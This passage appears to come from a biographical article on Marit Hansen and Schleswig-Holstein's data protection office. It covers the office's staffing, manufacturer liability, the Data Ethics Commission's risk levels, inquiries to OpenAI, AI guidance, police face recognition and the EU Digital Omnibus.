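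A low number of fines does not prove that the office is lenient, because many complaints are unfounded and organisations often correct a mistake once the authority writes to them. The fall in new inspections is more worrying. The ULD opened 22 inspections on its own initiative in 2024 and two in 2025, although it also continued many from the year before. People can complain only about what they can see, such as a neighbour's camera or an unanswered letter. They rarely find out that a company has been linking databases, which is the sort of practice Hansen's technical work was about.

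The most likely explanation is a lack of staff. The ULD's organisation chart, the *Geschäftsverteilungsplan* (2026), lists 37 employees in March 2026, twelve of them part-time. That is fewer than when Bäumler left in 2004. Meanwhile, the ULD's tasks have grown. Since September 2025 it has also supervised the handling of personal data under the EU's Data Act, which covers data generated by connected products such as electric toothbrushes. Since October 2025 it has also supervised the targeting of political advertising online.

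The federal government may take over some of the ULD's work. Its 2025 coalition agreement refers to concentrating data protection supervision in the federal commissioner's office "in the interest of business", and the federal and state governments have set a deadline of the end of 2027 for a reform. The ULD asks which businesses are meant. Large corporations might prefer a single authority in Bonn, while a small firm in Schleswig-Holstein benefits from one nearby that runs events and answers questions. The ULD proposes that where the same processing occurs in many states, one authority should examine it for all the others. This would save work and address the main complaint about the present system, that different authorities can judge the same product differently. The proposal also needs legislation, because authorities cannot assign themselves responsibilities.

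### Who answers for a badly designed product

The training academy could not change how Facebook worked, and Hansen believes that most controllers are in a similar position with the software they buy. The GDPR makes the controller responsible for data protection by design. Manufacturers appear only in recital 78, in the preamble, under which they are to be "encouraged" to take data protection into account. The ULD calls this the manufacturer gap. Its annual report includes a case in which owi21, a program that authorities use to handle minor offences, hindered a claim for deletion. The ULD concluded that the program needed a traceable deletion function, but the legal duty to delete rests with the authority that uses it.

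Hansen's argument is partly that controllers duplicate work. If manufacturers had supplied suitable products and standard documentation from the start, she says, controllers would not have felt that they each had to start from scratch. Hundreds of town halls may use the same program, and each has to find out what the program does with personal data, usually without access to the code. Certification helps little because the GDPR provides for certifying processing operations, not the products used in them. In December 2025 the DSK took up the same demand in a resolution calling on the EU to make IT manufacturers responsible when it reforms the GDPR.

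The best argument against this is that a manufacturer does not know what its customers will do. The same spreadsheet program can hold a football club's membership list or an employer's secret blacklist of trade unionists. Data protection law judges processing by its purpose, which only the controller decides. The objection is especially awkward for Hansen because her own definition of unlinkability depends on purpose and context. Controllers might also use a manufacturer's duty as an excuse for their own failures. Defenders of the present rule can add that it already puts indirect pressure on manufacturers, because controllers have a reason to buy only products that let them comply.

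That pressure works poorly where a few suppliers dominate and the customer is a school or a doctor's practice. The objection about purpose is stronger, but it only rules out holding manufacturers responsible for everything. The maker of a database cannot know whether its customer must erase a record after two years or ten, but it can make erasure possible, choose protective default settings and document where the data go.

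The EU has already passed similar legislation for security. The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027, requires manufacturers of connectable products to design them securely and to supply updates, generally for at least five years. The products may process only the data they need for their intended purpose. Manufacturers must state that purpose, so an authority can check the product against it. They must also explain how users can securely remove their data. The ULD describes such rules as gifts to data protection from cybersecurity law, and advises controllers to ask for the manufacturer's documentation when they buy.

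A similar duty in the GDPR would be workable, though the EU would have to decide how to treat free software written by volunteers. The Cyber Resilience Act largely exempts these volunteers. The question has practical importance for Schleswig-Holstein because the state government is replacing large suppliers' products with open-source software, a policy Hansen supports.

### Access to information, the DSK and an honorary doctorate

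Hansen is also responsible for access to information. The ULD wants the parliament to extend the access law to private companies in public ownership, such as municipal utilities, and to define more precisely when a request is too extensive. It also wants the law to make clear that applicants generally do not have to identify themselves. This would also serve data protection, because an authority should not collect a name it does not need.

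In 2023 she chaired the DSK, whose chair changes every year. Karlstad University in Sweden, a partner in several of her European research projects, made her an honorary doctor of its faculty of health, science and technology. The title page of the ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* (2024) already lists her as "Dr. h. c."

### The end of her term

In March 2026 the ULD still listed Hansen as its head, with Barbara Körffer as her deputy. According to the programme of its annual conference, *Sommerakademie 2026* (2026), she was to open a day on data protection by design.

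Hansen had warned the parliament early about a flaw in the act that established the ULD. If no successor is ready when a commissioner's term ends, the act allows an interim period of six months. After that, neither the former commissioner nor the deputy may run the office, so nobody would be entitled to lead it. She asked the parliament to correct this before her own term ended in September 2026.

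On 30 September 2026, ntv reported that Ambrock was soon to become the new commissioner. Counted from then, the interim period would last until about the end of March 2027. The parliament's term ends that spring, which leaves little time for delay.

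## Her positions on artificial intelligence, 2018 to 2026

Hansen's first major work on AI policy was as a member of the Data Ethics Commission, to which the federal government appointed her. The governing parties had agreed in early 2018 to set up the commission, which was to propose within a year how Germany should deal with data, algorithms and AI. She described the work in an article in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Wer verantwortet Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2020), a set of papers from a conference of socially engaged computer professionals.

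Despite the commission's name, few members had training in ethics. Lawyers were the largest group and far fewer members came from information technology, so they again had to deal with words that meant different things in different disciplines. They quickly agreed on abstract principles but began to disagree once they looked at details. Working through concrete scenarios helped. In October 2019 they presented a 240-page report with 75 recommendations, which every member supported, including the federations of German industry and of consumer organisations. The article does not show which recommendations came from Hansen.

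### Five levels of harm

About half the recommendations concern algorithmic systems, a wider term than AI that covers the software, the technology it runs on and the procedures around it. Hansen's example is a spam filter, which most people don't understand but can use safely if it moves suspicious messages to a folder they check now and then.

*Algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme* explains that the commission also distinguished decisions by how much they leave to a person. In an algorithm-based decision, a bank clerk uses a computed credit score as one piece of information. The decision is algorithm-driven if the score leaves the clerk little real choice, and algorithm-determined if the computer refuses the loan without a clerk's involvement.

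The commission proposed five levels of regulation. Clifford Chance's *Gutachten der Datenethikkommission zum Umgang mit Daten und algorithmischen Systemen* (2019) summarises the principle that the more harm an application could do, the more extensive the rules should be.

| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or little | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Measures such as a published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisors and later checks |
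| 3 | Regular or significant | Additional measures such as approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | Additional measures such as a live connection for constant supervision |
| 5 | Unacceptable | A complete or partial ban |

The level of supervision a program needs depends on its use. A program that sorts holiday photos needs no supervision, but a similar program that ranks applicants for social housing does.

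The law firm called this an important approach to designing the legal framework. *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK* (2020), from the digital industry association Bitkom, also opens by describing the whole opinion as an important contribution. There is a case for rules that cover all algorithmic systems, because a crude formula in a spreadsheet can deny someone a flat just as wrongly as a neural network can. Such rules could burden ordinary software, but level 1 exempts harmless programs. The boundaries are a harder problem, because "some" and "significant" harm leave much room for argument. Level 4 would also need many more supervisors, since an office as small as the ULD could hardly watch systems around the clock. The commission saw part of this difficulty and recommended a national centre of expertise to support the authorities responsible for each sector.

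In the same issue of FIfF-Kommunikation, Veronika Thiel raised a different concern, that companies talked a great deal about ethics but did little. She had collected 109 sets of ethical guidelines for software from 95 bodies for the organisation AlgorithmWatch. The five levels avoid her criticism only if a legislature adopts them. The consumer federation vzbv, a member of the commission, checked the government's progress six months later in its *Evaluierung* (2020). The European Commission cited the five levels in its white paper on AI in February 2020, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 also sets stricter rules for higher risks, up to outright bans.

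Hansen also deals with algorithms as commissioner for access to information. In October 2018 the conference of Germany's information-access commissioners, to which she belongs, published a joint position paper on algorithms in public administration. The commissioners wanted authorities to disclose a system's input and output data, how the system weighs the data, and what consequences the results have. Full disclosure could help people evade a system that looks for tax fraud, for instance, so some details may have to go only to supervisors. The binding rules on documentation and logging that the Data Ethics Commission called for would help in such cases, because supervisors could still reconstruct what happened.

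### Questions to OpenAI

In spring 2023 the Italian data protection authority stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data in ChatGPT. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so no single authority was in charge. In Germany the matter fell to the state authorities, as Thuringia's commissioner explained in TLfDI's *ChatGPT* (2023).

The ULD published its questions to OpenAI on 19 April 2023. According to DataGuidance's *Schleswig-Holstein*, the authorities in Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate were also involved. Hansen said the authorities wanted to know whether OpenAI had carried out a data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. They expected an answer by 11 June, as The Journal's *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT* reported. Other questions concerned security, the protection of children, data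 transfers outside the EU and the legal basis for using the data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Investigation of Data Protection Authority of Schleswig-Holstein into Open AI's*.

OpenAI's first answers evidently did not settle the matter. Hesse questioned the company again in October 2023, according to a parliamentary question in the Hessischer Landtag. IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023) reported that Rhineland-Palatinate sent 79 questions that month, many about sensitive information such as religion and health. In February 2024 OpenAI's Irish company became responsible for European users, which made the Irish data protection authority its lead supervisor. The German questions are not known to have led to a ban or a fine.

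On 2 May 2023, less than two weeks after the ULD published its questions, officials in Schleswig-Holstein's state chancellery proposed letting the administration use ChatGPT as an "assistance system", subject to conditions (Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein, *Zulässigkeit des Einsatzes von textbasierten Dialogsystemen unter Nutzung maschinellen Lernens*, 2023). The proposal was compatible with the ULD's questions, because an office can restrict what its staff type into a chatbot while a regulator examines how the company trained it. Still, the officials were preparing to rely on a system whose maker had not yet answered basic questions about its data.

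In August 2023, Hansen gave a keynote called *AI and Data Protection* at a summer school in Oslo. She started with the GDPR and then turned to examples of AI. That order suits a regulator, since the GDPR already applied to chatbots and the AI Act was not yet law.

Since November 2024 the ULD has also invited companies and public bodies to discuss AI at events called "Frag' für 'nen Freund" ("asking for a friend"). By the end of 2025 it had held five. The ULD says participants often ask whether they may train AI on data they already hold, and whether to run a language model themselves or use a provider's. The first question raises an old data protection problem, because the organisation usually collected the data for another purpose. The same problem arises when an employer uses real cases to train new staff.

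### Guidance for developers and operators

Much of the ULD's recent work on AI is guidance. The two main documents come from the DSK, with the ULD as one contributor. Hansen signed the foreword to the ULD's 2026 annual report, but the chapters on AI mostly use "we" to mean the office.

One covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions using an organisation's own documents. The system searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. The ULD describes RAG as an alternative to training the model further on the documents.

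The difference matters if someone has a right to have their data erased. Training spreads information across a model's numerical parameters, where nobody can simply find and remove one person's data. With RAG, the organisation can delete the document and its entry in the search index, and later answers will not draw on it. But the original model may still contain personal data from its first training. RAG also creates a risk, because a search across all of a company's files could show any employee a colleague's sick notes. The ULD says it pressed for advice on transparency, purpose limitation, data minimisation and people's rights.

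The other document recommends technical and organisational measures for developing and running AI systems. In 28 pages it addresses manufacturers and operators as well as controllers, which partly makes up for the GDPR's lack of duties for manufacturers, although guidance cannot bind them. It divides a system's life into four phases, and in each phase the DSK works through the Standard Data Protection Model's seven goals, which are the six protection goals plus data minimisation. Suppose a town hall wants AI to sort applications for housing benefit by urgency. The method would work roughly like this:

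1. **Design.** The town hall defines the purpose and the data it needs. Income and an eviction date may be relevant, but nationality probably isn't. It also decides how to keep the data separate from other files.
2. **Development.** The developer records where the training data came from and checks them for errors. If caseworkers used to neglect certain applicants, a model trained on their decisions may do the same. The developer also tests whether the model reveals details from old applications.
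3. **Introduction.** The town hall sets access rights and protective defaults, tells applicants about the system and makes sure that caseworkers can overrule its ranking.
4. **Operation and monitoring.** Staff watch for new errors, for example after a change in the benefit rules. They need a way to correct or erase data, and a way to process applications if the system fails.

The order is useful because some mistakes are expensive to fix later. If developers train a model on data they should not have used, they may have to train it again. However, the document cannot specify how many errors are acceptable, and a caseworker with 200 applications to process may accept the computer's ranking without much thought. The decision would then be algorithm-driven in the Data Ethics Commission's sense, even if the town hall did not intend it to be.

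The ULD has also been working with the Landesrechnungshof, the state audit office, on a guide to auditing AI. Auditors first establish whether a program is an AI system under the AI Act, which means it must be machine-based, act with at least some independence and infer outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It need not keep learning while in use. The guide then links the system's risks to most of the familiar protection goals, and adds whether the system achieves its purpose and is worth the money. At the end of 2025 the ULD expected the guide to be finished in spring 2026. This could be a sensible way to extend supervision, because the audit office's staff could ask questions that the small ULD has no time to ask.

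The partners in TRUMAN, a research project funded by the European Commission, are studying technical solutions. These include federated learning, which trains a shared model without moving the data from their source, and synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones. The partners are also studying differential privacy, which adds calculated noise so that the results reveal very little about any one person. The ULD contributes mainly legal expertise. It expects some goals to conflict. For instance, complete data can make a system more accurate, but data minimisation requires leaving some out.

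Human control is central to TRUMAN, whose partners want people to be able to supervise particular applications at every stage, from collecting data to running the model. Hansen does not discuss loss of control over advanced AI in her article on the Data Ethics Commission, her comments on OpenAI or her 2026 foreword, and her support for human oversight does not show her view on that question.

### Face recognition and data analysis by the police

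The ULD's sharpest recent objections concern the state's use of AI. In 2025 Schleswig-Holstein's interior ministry drafted a bill that would let the police identify people in public places by face recognition, compare faces with material from the internet and analyse data automatically. The bill would also make ordinary video surveillance in public easier.

Such powers could help the police because a computer can look for a wanted person among thousands of passers-by, or find a connection between two police files that no officer would have time to compare. The ministry had to show that the police need these powers and that the benefit justifies the intrusion. The ULD, which the ministry consulted, said the draft's explanations did not establish the need. It also proposed changes to individual provisions.

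Its main concern was that the measures would affect large numbers of people, most of whom had given no reason for suspicion. For example, if 50,000 people pass a camera in a day, one of them is wanted, and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will produce about 50 false alarms. Even if it also finds the wanted person, about 98 percent of the people it flags will be innocent. A more accurate system would produce fewer false alarms but would still have to scan all 50,000 faces.

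Existing law also sets limits. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court found Hesse's and Hamburg's rules on automated police data analysis unconstitutional because they allowed serious intrusions without a sufficient threshold. The AI Act allows police to use real-time facial recognition in public only for narrow purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. It also bans AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, which could restrict the planned comparison with online material.

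The state parliament first debated the bill on 6 May 2026. The debate also covered software that looks for suspicious behaviour, and experts doubted that the bill was constitutional, according to Schwarzbeck's *Wie aus einem dystopischen Science-Fiction-Film* (2026). On 6 October the coalition of Christian Democrats and Greens was still planning the law despite fierce criticism from within the Green party, according to Geißlinger's *Grünen-Politiker über Polizeigesetzpläne* (2026). The ULD will soon have a new head, so the next comments on the bill may come from Hansen's successor.

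In her foreword to the annual report, Hansen writes that data are power. As an example of the danger, she cites the American immigration agency ICE, which uses smart glasses and body cameras with face recognition to check people against databases. She does not name any German police force there, but the technology is much the same.

The ULD raised similar objections to two other plans. One plan was to give Germany's media regulators a tool, possibly an AI system, to search broadcasts and websites for violations. The ULD wanted the regulators to start from a complaint or another concrete lead. The other was an EU proposal to make messaging services scan private messages for child abuse. The ULD opposed it partly because AI would have to recognise previously unknown material and could report innocent people to the authorities. EU governments later agreed to allow scanning without requiring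 it, but the ULD expects the debate to continue.

### Anonymity and the Digital Omnibus

AI also weakens older ways of protecting people's identities. The ULD's IT laboratory warns that AI can partly reverse pixelation, blurring and voice distortion. The result is inexact but can be good enough to recognise someone, so the ULD no longer considers these methods sufficient for protecting people in news reports. AI can also find patterns that connect supposedly anonymous records with other data. Older laws were written on the assumption that this took great effort, but it now takes far less.

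Anonymity in Pfitzmann and Hansen's sense depends on the attacker, so a dataset can lose its protection without changing. One of the laboratory's examples is the undercover police officer. Nearly everyone now leaves traces on social networks, so AI may be able to spot an invented identity by its lack of a past there.

In 2025, while identification was becoming easier, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law and reduce the burden on business. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. For example, a hospital might replace patients' names with codes and send the records to a company that cannot decode them. The records would remain personal data for the hospital,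 but the company could treat them as outside the GDPR.

There is a reasonable argument for this, since the company may have no practical way of finding out who the patients are, and the EU Court of Justice has held that whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. The ULD objects to the wording. It argues that if the European Commission only wanted to write the court's rulings into the law, the Commission failed, because its definition doesn't match them. Parts of the existing case law could become useless, and the courts would have to start again. The European Data Protection Board shared the criticism. The uncertainty also delayed the Board's guidelines on anonymisation, which the ULD was helping to write.

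The objection is persuasive, particularly given the laboratory's findings. A company that cannot identify anyone in its records today may be able to next year with a better AI tool. If it has treated the records as not covered by the GDPR, it may have passed them on by then.

The ULD supports some reforms, including duties on manufacturers and better protection of children's data. It wants to argue for these in the "digital fitness check", a broader review of EU digital law. It considers that review more suitable because the omnibus procedure left no room to discuss such ideas properly.

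The part of the package that amends the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also bans AI apps that create fake nude pictures of people from 2 December 2026. This addresses one form of the deepfakes that the ULD's laboratory had described as a particular threat to personal rights. The amendment did not change the GDPR's definition of personal data. The postponement affects police face recognition because the AI Act classes remote biometric identification as high-risk. If Schleswig-Holstein passes its police bill soon, the police could start using such systems before those duties apply, although the AI Act's bans are already in force.
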